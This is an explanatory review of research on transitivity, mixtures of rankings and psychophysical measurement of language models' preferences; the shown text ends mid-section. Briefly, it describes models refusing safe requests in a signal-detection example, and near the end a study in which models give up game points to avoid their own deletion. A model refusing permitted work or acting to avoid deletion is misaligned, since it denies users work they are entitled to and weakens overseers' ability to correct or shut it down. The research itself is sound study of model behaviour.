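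In the earlier example, a language model chose the kayak over the horse 70% of the time, and each of them over the parrot 80% of the time. Around the circle, the shares are 0.70 for kayak over horse, 0.80 for horse over parrot and 0.20 for parrot over kayak. With 100 answers per pair, raising the last share to one half gives 38.5 and lowering the other two to one half gives 55.0. The statistic is the smaller value, 38.5, which easily meets the condition. With the same shares but only ten answers per pair, the statistic is 3.85, which is too small to meet it.

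The threshold comes from the null case that is hardest to distinguish from a ranking, in which x ties with y, y ties with z, and z always beats x. In a large sample, there is a 25% chance that both tied shares fall below one half and a 50% chance that exactly one does. The threshold c therefore solves ½P(χ²₁ > c) + ¼P(χ²₂ > c) = 0.05, where χ²₁ and χ²₂ are chi-square variables with one and two degrees of freedom. In this worst case, the false-alarm rate is still about 5% with ten answers per pair, but it is 12% with four.

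Toyoda proves that the threshold needs no correction for the number of options. Every triple has to pass, so additional triples cannot make a false conclusion more likely than in the worst case with three options. In simulations with 3, 10 and 15 options and at least 100 answers per pair, the worst-case false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%. An older test, which assumes that no pair is close to a tie, produced far more false alarms in the worst case, and its error rate rose with the number of answers.

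A long list is hard to verify because every triple must pass. A tie between the kayak and the horse isn't a problem if both clearly beat the parrot, but three nearly tied options can prevent the whole list from passing. A list of 500 outcomes probably contains many such triples. The test also requires the same number of answers for every pair, and it covers only the weak condition.

A researcher who can read the exact choice probabilities for a prompt from the first token has no sampling error to test for, and can check the conditions directly for that prompt. Even so, a cycle with all three probabilities at 0.501 would have little practical importance.

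### Film preferences under two nulls

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, compared a set of choices with both a coin-flip tournament and a fitted Bradley-Terry model. They drew pairs from a list of 200 films and asked eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral which film they preferred. Each model made 20,000 choices at temperature 0, and all eight favoured critically acclaimed films over commercial hits that critics had ignored.

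Jee and Shaw examined every triple of films in which all three pairs had been compared. Depending on the model, between 3.8% and 12.7% of these triples were cyclic. Coin flips would have produced 25.0%, and answers simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry models produced between 16.1% and 19.9%. The Bradley-Terry figures are high partly because the study deliberately paired films of similar fitted strength, for which the predicted choices are close to even. For the same reason, the percentages are not comparable with those from studies that pair options at random.

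The gap from 25.0% shows that the choices contain a ranking, and the fitted strengths also predicted 69% to 83% of held-out choices. Jee and Shaw conclude from the second comparison that the choices are more coherent than the Bradley-Terry model assumes. However, the Bradley-Terry null treats each answer as a fresh random draw, whereas language models asked about the same pair ten times at temperature 0 gave their majority answer between 95.9% and 100% of the time on average. Fixed answers that mostly follow a ranking will form fewer cycles than fresh draws from the fitted probabilities. The result is evidence against Bradley-Terry noise, but it does not rule out real cycles.

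A single ranking with no noise would be a much stricter null, because it allows no cycles at all. Three of the eight models never changed an answer in 400 repeated calls, yet every model had cycles in at least 3.8% of triples. Random variation between identical calls therefore probably doesn't explain the cycles in those three models, unless their answers varied more on closely matched films than on the pairs used for the repeats. A position effect could also cause cycles. The study randomised the order of the films on every query, so a model that picks the first film in close cases would give inconsistent answers. Repeating the cyclic triples several times with the films in each order would show whether the cycles persist after accounting for both random variation and position.

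## Whether language model choices fit one ordering or several

When a language model's choices form a cycle, the model may be switching between consistent rankings, or it may have no ranking of those options. Two studies from 2026 test these explanations and appear to disagree. Wasson and colleagues found that most of their sets of moral choices fit one ordering and few fit a mixture of orderings. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture usually predicts choices better than a single ordering.

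### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson's group used seven principles from moral psychology: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they took six one-sentence violations that people had already rated for wrongness and sorted them into six blocks, from most to least severe. In the fourth block, the sanctity violation is a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body, and the loyalty violation is a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

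The seven violations in a block make 21 pairs. Five language models judged every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities, all read from the first token. A set fits one ordering at the 0.5 level, the weak condition, if a single ranking agrees with the majority choice on every pair. At the 0.9 level, every choice must follow the ranking with probability at least 0.9. With seven options, the triangle inequalities cannot fully test whether the choices fit a mixture of rankings, so the group used a program to search for weights on all 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

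| Language model (12 sets each) | One ordering, 0.5 level | One ordering, 0.9 level | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Random choices would produce almost none of the 36. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs can give 2²¹ patterns, about 2.1 million, and only 7! = 5,040 of them are transitive. A random set therefore has a probability of about 0.0024 of fitting one ordering.

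The other 24 sets each contain at least one cycle, and sampling error can't be the cause because there was no sampling. Most of these sets are still close to a ranking. In 21 of the 24, only one or two of the 35 triples are cyclic, whereas choosing by coin toss would make nearly nine cyclic on average. The published results list the cyclic triples without their probabilities, so we can't tell whether some cycles depend on a pair that is almost exactly tied.

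The 0.9 level measures decisiveness as well as order, and it depends on the temperature, which was 1. At temperature 0.5, a choice probability of 0.75 would become 0.9, so more sets would probably pass, but the count of 36 would stay the same. An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 were generally transitive, with violations only in the versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

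### Why so few sets fit a mixture

In this study, none of the 24 sets of choices with a cycle fits a mixture of orderings, so switching between rankings does not fully explain any of them. A mixture is most useful for explaining cycles, because one ordering can't explain them. All 13 sets that do fit a mixture also fit one ordering.

However, the mixture test is very strict when choices are nearly certain. Suppose a language model ranks x above y above z, and let e be the probability that it chooses against this ranking on a given pair. The triangle inequality then becomes:

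e(x,z) ≤ e(x,y) + e(y,z)

With error rates of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0003, the model follows its ranking at least 99.97% of the time on every pair, yet it fails the mixture test. Detecting this failure by sampling would take more than 100,000 answers per pair. At least three of the eight sets that pass at the 0.9 level fail the mixture test, so those failures come from very consistent choices.

Wasson and colleagues allow a tolerance for rounding error, but their manuscript has a placeholder instead of its value. They also don't report how far each failing set is from the nearest mixture. The readings may not be exact, since Jee and Shaw found that some commercial language models change their answers between identical calls at temperature 0. The 47 failures therefore show that a mixture usually doesn't fit exactly, but it could still be a good approximation. The choice probabilities are public,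 so someone could calculate the smallest change that would make each set fit.

### Reversed orders and pooled choices

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons, but that count doesn't show how large each change was. Where GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek produced a ranking in both orders, at most 3 of the 21 pairs switched places. For Llama 4, Gemini and Grok, between 17 and 20 of the 21 pairs did, so the second ranking was nearly the reverse of the first.

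A position effect does not explain these reversals well. In the original order, the three models ranked the violations much as GPT-5.2 did. In the first block, for example, both Grok and GPT-5.2 put liberty, physical care and fairness at the top, and authority and loyalty at the bottom. A position effect strong enough to reverse nearly every choice in one order should have distorted the ranking in the other order too. A scoring error could produce the same pattern, if the answers "1" and "2" were not swapped back for the reversed prompts. This is only a possibility, and checking the public data could settle it. Such an error would not affect the table, because reversing every choice in a set neither creates nor removes cycles, and does not change the fit to a mixture of orderings.

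Wasson's group averaged the 12 probabilities that each language model gave for each pair of principles. For every model except Llama 4, the averages fit both a single ordering and a mixture of orderings. In these averages, violations of physical care ranked as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Gemini's averages fit a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets of probabilities did.

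Averaging makes a mixture easier to fit because opposite choices cancel and the probabilities move towards one half. If all three probabilities in a triple lie between one third and two thirds, they can't violate the triangle inequality. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so averaging can create a fit but never remove one. For a single ordering, averaging can create or remove a fit. In the group's example, P(x over y), P(y over z) and P(x over z) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set follows a ranking, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

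GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block in both orders, although Wasson and colleagues write that the pooled rankings match none of the separate sets. Their statement is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The pooled agreement between models may also come from the examples, since people had rated the physical-care violation as worse than the loyalty violation in every block. If a model ranks sanctity differently when the violation changes from a drunk man's proposition to a meal on a corpse, the difference need not be an inconsistency, because the model is judging a different act.

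### Testing one ordering with equal noise

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight language models four tasks, each with 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. Before fitting a mixture, the group tested whether one ordering with equal, independent noise could explain the choices:

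1. Score each item by its average win rate against the other 49.
2. Fit a rising curve, of any shape, that turns the difference between two items' scores into a choice probability.
3. For each triple ranked x, y, z by score, measure how far P(x over z) falls below the larger of the other two probabilities, counting zero if it doesn't, and average over all triples.
4. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve and compare their average shortfalls with the real one.

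Choice probabilities fell short of the strong condition by significantly more than the curve predicted in every combination of language model, task, wording and presentation order. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway-car dilemmas.

This result is evidence against equal, independent noise, but it doesn't rule out a single ordering, which can also violate the strong condition if the noise is unequal. It also doesn't establish that there are cycles. Chawla's group adapted its test from related work by Singh and Davidov. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) divides a pattern of preferences into a part that follows one scale and a cyclic part. Rejecting the single scale means the cyclic part isn't zero, but the preferences are intransitive only if that part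 is large enough to outweigh the other.

The simulated data also use average win rates in place of underlying scores. This approximation works if the scores lie close together, which is doubtful for a language model that always picks New York as larger than almost every other city on the list. Simulating choices from a known ordering with widely spaced scores would show how often the test gives a false alarm.

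### How labels could create cycles

Label bias is a more specific worry. Chawla and colleagues write that their results hold after controlling for it, but their appendix reports separate tests only for wording and order. Their printed algorithm also draws the two label letters once per pair, before it goes through the eight prompts. If the code does the same, each item keeps its letter in all eight prompts, and taking more samples or fixing the prompt does not remove the effect of a preference for one letter.

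Suppose three jokes are equally funny, but a preference for certain letters moves each choice probability from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6 at random. A quarter of such triples would be cycles. The errors average to zero over many pairs, but the average shortfall would be 0.075 even with unlimited samples, because the test counts probabilities that are too low and ignores those that are too high. The excess the group measured on jokes ranged from 0.011 to 0.058, so a modest letter preference could account for much of it if many jokes are nearly tied. Pairs with a clear winner would contribute much less.

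Such effects are plausible in moral dilemmas too. Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that biases in how options are presented had confounded earlier results on moral judgement tasks. Randomly assigning new letters to the options in each prompt would remedy this.

### Fitting several orderings

The mixture model in Chawla and colleagues gives each ordering k a weight π(k), a set of scores θ(k,x) and a coin-toss rate α(k). For each answer, the chooser draws an ordering according to the weights. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α(k), and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry formula for that ordering:

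P(x over y) = Σ π(k) · [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(−(θ(k,x) − θ(k,y))))]

The sum runs over at most five orderings. To count how many orderings matter, the group calculates exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)), where π(k) is the weight of ordering k. The result is 2 for two equally weighted orderings and about 1.4 if one of the two has 90% of the weight.

| Chooser | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
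|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. Counts near 5 also need caution because 5 is the maximum, and in simulations the method recovered five orderings less accurately than smaller numbers of orderings.

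Eight of the 28 fits for language models yield one ordering, but the earlier test rejects one ordering with equal noise in all eight. For OLMo 3 on half-lives, the typical excess shortfall was 0.077, one of the largest in the study. Something other than a mixture must cause the violations in these eight cases, perhaps unequal noise, labels or pairs that are hard to compare.

In the runaway-car task, people's answers divide into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, spares doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 follows one ordering, which has a rank correlation of 0.68 with the largest human one. Gemma 3 has two orderings that resemble neither, and its overall ranking is almost unrelated to Gemma 4's, with a correlation of 0.06. The human orderings may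 belong to different people, but a language model's answers all come from the same model, so its orderings are harder to interpret.

A mixture of five orderings of 50 items has 254 parameters, compared with 49 for Bradley-Terry, so Chawla's group tested the mixture on pairs left out of the fit. It matched or beat both single-ordering models (with and without coin tosses) for most combinations of language model and task, with the largest gains on the half-life and runaway car tasks. Label effects can't easily explain this improvement, because the letters were drawn independently for each pair. The improvement is therefore better evidence of structure than the number of violations.

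But the group did not compare the mixture with one ordering whose noise differs between items. The city task shows why this comparison matters. In two of DeepSeek-R1's orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, Denver is the third-largest city on the list, nearly level with New York. In the ordering with the most weight, it is 41st. Its true rank among US cities is 19th. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate the strong condition, compared with a task average of 5.7%. An appendix gives a rate of 42% for the same language model and task without explaining the difference.

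The mixture treats Denver as a disagreement between whole rankings of cities. Under Thurstone's Case III, DeepSeek-R1 could instead have one ranking with a very noisy estimate for Denver. Under the mixture, Denver jumps between third and 41st, so it should beat a city ranked tenth about as often as one ranked 35th. Under Case III, its estimate varies smoothly around one value, so it should beat the city ranked 35th noticeably more often. Chawla and colleagues call the factual cases structured confusion rather than plural values, and they acknowledge that their method can't separate several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

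### How a rejected mixture can predict better

Chawla's mixture model is made of Bradley-Terry models and coin tosses, which are all random utility models, so its predictions always fit some mixture of orderings in the sense that Wasson and colleagues test. If a set of exact choice probabilities fits no mixture of orderings, then neither Chawla's model nor a single Bradley-Terry model can be correct for that set. Prediction tests compare these models with each other, and one false model can fit the data much better than another.

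The adviser who chose against his one ranking 10% of the time on two pairs and 30% of the time on the third shows how this can happen:

| | P(x over y) | P(y over z) | P(x over z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Best Bradley-Terry fit | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Closest mixture of orderings | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The mixture is off by about 3 points on each pair and Bradley-Terry by about 17, though the exact test rejects both. The closest mixture gives 73% of the weight to the ranking (x, y, z) and about 13% each to (y, z, x) and (z, x, y), or 2.1 effective orderings. But the adviser has only one ranking and makes more mistakes on one pair, so the mixture includes two rankings the adviser doesn't have. These extra rankings could improve predictions for unseen pairs only if the mistakes followed a pattern, for example if one item were hard to place against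 all the others.

Wasson's group tested one wording and one order at a time. Chawla's group ran its violation test separately for each wording and order, but fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all eight prompts. The model may therefore use different orderings for different prompts, rather than several for the same prompt. Fitting the mixture to each prompt separately would check this.

Reasoning before answering may also affect whether a model's choices fit one ordering or several. Wasson's language models answered immediately, while some of Chawla's reasoned first, and a model could apply different rankings in different passages of reasoning. The two highest counts in the runaway-car task belong to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, which both reason, but these models also differ from the others in many other ways. Comparing the same language model with reasoning on and off would be a better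 test. Chawla and colleagues also suggest looking for the orderings in the text of the reasoning or in the model's internal activity, which would provide evidence beyond the choices themselves.

### Cycles in model judges

Developers often rank language models by having another model judge which of two answers to an instruction is better, then counting how often each model's answers win. If the judge's preferences form cycles, the ranking can depend on which opponents each model faces. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges of answers from 20 language models. They averaged each choice probability over both orders of the two answers and counted averages from 0.475 to 0.525 as ties. In four trios of models, GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%.

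Most of these violations are inconsistent ties rather than cycles, such as when A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. A judge that prefers A to B with probability 0.52, B to C with probability 0.52, and A to C with probability 0.54 follows the Bradley-Terry formula, yet it would count as intransitive. Without the tie rule, the rates fall to 0.25–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, while coin tosses would give 25%. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts inconsistent ties as violations, so its rates aren't comparable with counts of cycles.

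The low rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo doesn't make it a good judge. On more than 96% of instructions, reversing the order of the two answers changed its choice for at least one pair in the trio. Xu and colleagues suggest that once averaging removes this position effect, other fixed biases decide the result, such as a preference for longer answers. Such a bias can keep the rate low, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle.

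With three closely matched competitors, GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 cycles, all but one on instructions where order changed at least one of its choices. Order changed none of its choices on 217 instructions. Asking the judge to reason first raised that number to 301, but it also raised the number of cycles to 47. Xu and colleagues think reasoning brings out conflicting criteria. Noise is another possible cause, because they ran each order only twice and reasoning adds variation between runs. More runs per order would show whether the extra cycles persist.

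When the group averaged GPT-4-Turbo's choices over all instructions, it found no cycles among the 1,140 possible trios of 20 competing models. When it used one randomly chosen answer per comparison instead of the average of four, it found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Averaging over instructions is another form of pooling, so an overall ranking without cycles doesn't show that the judge is consistent on individual instructions.

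In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small language models decide which of two people should get priority for housing or emergency care. The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of people grew, but a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores predicts a steep fall. This is weaker evidence against one ordering than it seems, because the smaller groups were random subsets of the full list. On average, a random subset has the same share of cyclic triples as the full list, whatever rule produced the choices.

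Of the three judges, Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles in all four data sets. Qwen2.5 7B had the most cycles in three of the four, yet it gave the most similar rankings when the group repeated the whole procedure. A ranking built from many comparisons can therefore be highly repeatable even when the choices behind it contain many cycles.

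## Measuring how finely a model discriminates

A kayak and a horse differ in kind, so only a model's choices can show how far apart it places them. If the alternative to the kayak is a sum of money, an experimenter can raise the sum step by step and record how large an increase it takes to change the model's choices. Psychologists have studied people's senses this way since the nineteenth century, and their methods separate how finely a person discriminates from the point at which that person switches from one answer to the other.

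### From weights to values

In 1834 the physiologist Ernst Weber reported that the smallest difference people can detect between two weights is roughly a fixed proportion of the weight. Someone who can just tell 110 grams from 100 needs about 1,100 grams to notice a difference from 1,000. Psychologists call this smallest difference the just noticeable difference, and its ratio to the starting amount, here 0.1, the Weber fraction. They commonly count a difference as just noticeable when people judge it correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy.

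In 1860 Gustav Fechner turned the just noticeable difference into a unit of sensation by assuming that all such differences feel equally large. With a Weber fraction of 0.1, each just noticeable increase multiplies the weight by 1.1. It takes about 24 steps to get from 100 grams to 1,000, and another 24 to get from 1,000 to 10,000, so sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight.

Thurstone extended the method from weights to attitudes. In 1927, the year he published his law of comparative judgment, he had students compare crimes by seriousness. Seriousness has no physical unit like the gram, so he could only measure the difference between two crimes by how often people told them apart. But his example of three specimens with unequal dispersions showed that people can notice a larger difference only as often as a smaller one if their impressions of the more different pair are noisier.

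With values, the mismatch can be extreme. If a model prefers a kayak plus a dollar to the kayak alone as reliably as it prefers a horse to a parrot, the two differences are equal in Fechner's unit, but the first is worth a dollar and the second may be worth hundreds. The size of the unit also varies between models, so three just noticeable differences in a small model may be a larger gap in value than three in a large one.

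### Sensitivity and bias

An observer may also lean towards one answer whatever the evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, measures this lean separately. It assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence and that the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of case, in units of the noise. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If H is the rate of correct "yes" answers, F is the rate of false alarms and z is the inverse of Φ, then:

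d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies these formulas to refusals, counting refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 30% of safe ones, then 70% and 10% after its system prompt changes. Its d′ is 1.81 both times, while c rises from −0.38 to 0.38. The model refuses less readily but distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones as well as before.

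Models can differ from one another in the same way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a test of when to use a software tool. Their accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, averaged over cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't. But one model rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and the other used it in most cases, including many that didn't need it.

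A bias moves the threshold for all cases alike, so it cannot push sensitivity below zero. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies this to models that judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Their answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round, which no bias could cause. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well. A model whose answers discriminate poorly may therefore have the information it needs but fail to use it.

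### A curve for a preference

In a choice between money and a kayak, no answer counts as a hit, so d′ has no direct equivalent. The experimenter can instead plot a psychometric function, which shows how the probability that the model chooses the money changes with the amount offered.

Suppose N dollars have utility a ln N + b, the form that Mazeika's group fitted to amounts of a good, and the kayak has utility v. Let the noise in the comparison be normal with standard deviation σ. The model then takes the money with probability:

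P = Φ((a ln N + b − v) / σ)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a gives:

P = Φ((ln N − m) / s), where m = (v − b)/a and s = σ/a

P is one half when ln N equals m, so the indifference point is e^m dollars. The spread, s, is the distance on the logarithmic scale over which P rises from 50% to 84%. The formula assumes Weber's law because s doesn't depend on v, so the same percentage increase from the indifference point has the same effect on the model's choices whether the alternative is worth $5 or $5,000.

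Multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same factor changes no choices, so the indifference point m and the spread s stay the same. If the model cares twice as much about both money and kayaks but the noise is unchanged, m stays the same and s halves, just as it would if the noise had halved. So m shows how the model trades one good for the other regardless of the noise, while s depends on both the noise and how much the model cares about the goods. If the model cares more only about money, m generally changes too.

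Here are two models that are both indifferent between the kayak and $500:

| Money offered | $300 | $400 | $450 | $500 | $550 | $625 | $800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the money, spread 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Takes the money, spread 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An experimenter who offered only $550 would conclude that the second model values money more than the first, while one who offered only $450 would conclude the opposite. The full curves show that both models put the same price on a kayak and differ only in how sharply they distinguish sums near that price. The first model takes the money 75% of the time at an offer of $701, and the second does so at $535.

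Two real models come close to this example. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had 12 models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. It separately estimated how much each model penalised risk and how steeply its choices responded to differences in value. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B had almost the same risk penalty (0.0031 and 0.0033), but the 14B model's choices responded twice as steeply. If one investment is better by two units on the fitted utility scale, the estimates imply that the smaller model picks it 65% of the time and the larger one 78%, once the position effect is removed.

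Steepness and trade-off can also change separately within a model. When four of the models reasoned before answering, the estimated steepness rose in all four, though only slightly in one. The risk penalty rose in two and fell in two.

The logarithm in the formula is an assumption, and asking models to rate amounts is a poor way to check it. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. When nine models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the ratings barely grew with the amount, following power laws with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37, where 1 would mean proportional growth. When two of the models rated all the sums in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices between gambles and sure sums better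 than the amounts of money did.

An experimenter should therefore estimate the curve from choices. Even if the utility of money isn't logarithmic, the indifference point is still the amount at which choices split evenly, provided the offers include amounts on both sides of it. But a spread measured near $500 may not hold near $5,000.

### What flattens the curve

Temperature is the simplest influence on the spread. When a model answers with a single letter, doubling the temperature doubles the spread but does not change the indifference point for that presentation order.

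When models write out answers, temperature also changes what they write, which can make a sensitivity measure misleading. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer factual questions at seven temperatures and measured how well the probability each model gave its own answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This sensitivity rose with temperature in every condition, but one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34% between the lowest and highest settings. Cacioli attributes the rise to a wider range of probabilities at higher temperatures, and that range does not measure how much the model knows.

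A model may also lapse, giving an answer that has nothing to do with the amounts, perhaps because it misread the prompt. If the sharper model in the table answered at random on a fifth of prompts, it would take $800 only 90% of the time and would still take $300 10% of the time. A curve that has to run from 0 to 1 can fit such data only by stretching the spread. The usual remedy is to fit a floor g and a lapse rate l along with the other two numbers:

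P = g + (1 − g − l) · Φ((ln N − m) / s)

Lapses in one direction also move the point where choices split evenly. If the model defaulted to the kayak on a fifth of prompts, its curve would level off at 0.8 and cross one half at $516 instead of $500. If it defaulted to the kayak on more than half, the curve would never reach one half.

Dong and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked 44 models whether using a tool, such as a humidifier, is a wise choice in a given situation, such as a very dry room. A rule scored each action from −3 to 3 by how much closer it would bring the room to normal. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's "yes" answers, treating its slope as sensitivity and its crossing point as the criterion. Of the 21 models with a well-estimated crossing point, nine said "yes" less than half the time at every score, so their crossing points exist only on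 the fitted curves.

A steeper slope in this study mainly means a larger jump in "yes" answers between harmful actions and the rest. Models with steeper slopes may grade helpful actions no more finely than other models do. The share of "yes" answers jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and stayed nearly flat on either side, and no model reliably said "yes" more often at 3 than at 1. A step function predicted held-out answers as well as the smooth curve did.

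A position effect can also flatten the curve. Suppose the sharper model in the table favours whichever option comes first, so that it switches to the money at $409 when the money comes first and at $611 when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, its curve still crosses one half at $500. But it now takes the money 41% of the time at $450 and 57% of the time at $550, almost exactly like the blunter model. The two models differ clearly only at amounts further from $500, such as $625, where the sharper model takes the money 80% of the time and the blunter one 67%. Fitting a separate m for each order, with a shared s, recovers the true spread.

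Position effects concentrate near the indifference point, where the curve is steepest. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had seven open-weight models choose between two investments and counted how often they picked the same position after the investments swapped places. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the investment with the higher return was also riskier, and in 42% of comparisons between investments with equal fitted utility.

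Other biases can shift the indifference point itself. If a model has a constant lean k towards the kayak, the indifference point on the logarithmic scale becomes m + k/a. If the utilities later double but the lean stays the same, the shift is halved, and the model's price for a kayak appears to change even though its values have kept the same proportions. Dong and colleagues saw a similar drift within several model families, where the crossing point moved towards zero as models grew. Rising sensitivity alone explains part of that movement.

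Reversing the question can isolate one such bias, a preference for the word "no". When the group asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, "no" became the answer in favour of acting, so this preference shifted the crossing point in the opposite direction. The preference accounted for nearly all of the apparent reluctance to act in 4 of the 16 models tested. In the other 12, reluctance remained without it.

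### Weber's law in language models

Comparing quantities is a useful test case because the right answer is known. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, examined how models with 7 to 8 billion parameters represent durations, distances, and numbers from 1 to 1,000. In both models he had chosen in advance, and at every layer he had planned to test, the gap between the internal representations of two quantities tracked their ratio better than their difference. The internal scale is therefore roughly logarithmic, like Fechner's.

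The models' answers were less orderly. Asked which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", Llama-3-8B had a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli gives for people. Mistral-7B's was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. When comparing digits, Mistral-7B was right exactly half the time because it kept choosing the same position. Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later as an exploratory test, had a Weber fraction of 0.18.

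These fractions are weak evidence of human-like discrimination, partly because their 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen). Llama's accuracy also rises less than it should as the numbers get further apart. If the threshold is 75% correct, an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 should be right about 57% of the time when one number is 5% larger, and practically always when it is three times as large. Llama was right 75% of the time on the 5% pairs and 89% on the threefold pairs. Its errors on the easy pairs look like lapses, perhaps in reading the number words, and its success on the hard ones suggests that it often works out the exact numbers.

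On durations and distances, both main models performed at chance, even though they had logarithmic internal scales for these too. Cacioli takes this as evidence that a well-ordered representation does not guarantee good discrimination. But the questions mixed units, such as 1 year and 200 days, so the models may have failed to convert the units. He had planned a single-unit version for this case but did not run it. His stronger evidence is that altering the internal representation of magnitude affected Llama's answers most in an early layer, and had little specific effect in a later layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest.

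In a follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) measured how much a model's internal representation of a number varies across five sentences. In people and animals, noise grows in proportion to the quantity. In the models, the variation shrank as numbers grew, and Cacioli concludes that they lack the noise pattern behind Weber's law. However, these models represent numbers on a logarithmic scale, where constant noise is equivalent to proportional noise on an ordinary scale. By his fitted exponents, the total variation fell by only 19% to 27% between 1 and 1,000, which is not far from constant. Along the direction that encodes magnitude, it fell by 44% to 77%, so the departure from Weber's law there is real but smaller than his comparison implies. He also measured variation across contexts, which may differ from the noise across repeated answers to one prompt.

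A model's capacity, meaning how much information it can encode, may affect how finely it tells quantities apart. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) found that image-generating models' ability to discriminate numbers of objects depended on their capacity. The highest-capacity model had a Weber fraction of 0.11, at least as fine as that of adult humans.

### Switching points in language models' choices

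*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) measured psychometric functions for choices with no right answer. Eight models were told to maximise their points in a game where they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also had an unwelcome consequence for the model, such as deletion or reduced computing power, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers collected 50 answers at each intensity and fitted a logistic curve.

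Intensity had a significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence. The text counts 15 of these with a switching point inside the range of 0 to 10, though the published table lists 16. When deletion was the consequence, three models switched at similar intensities but with very different spreads:

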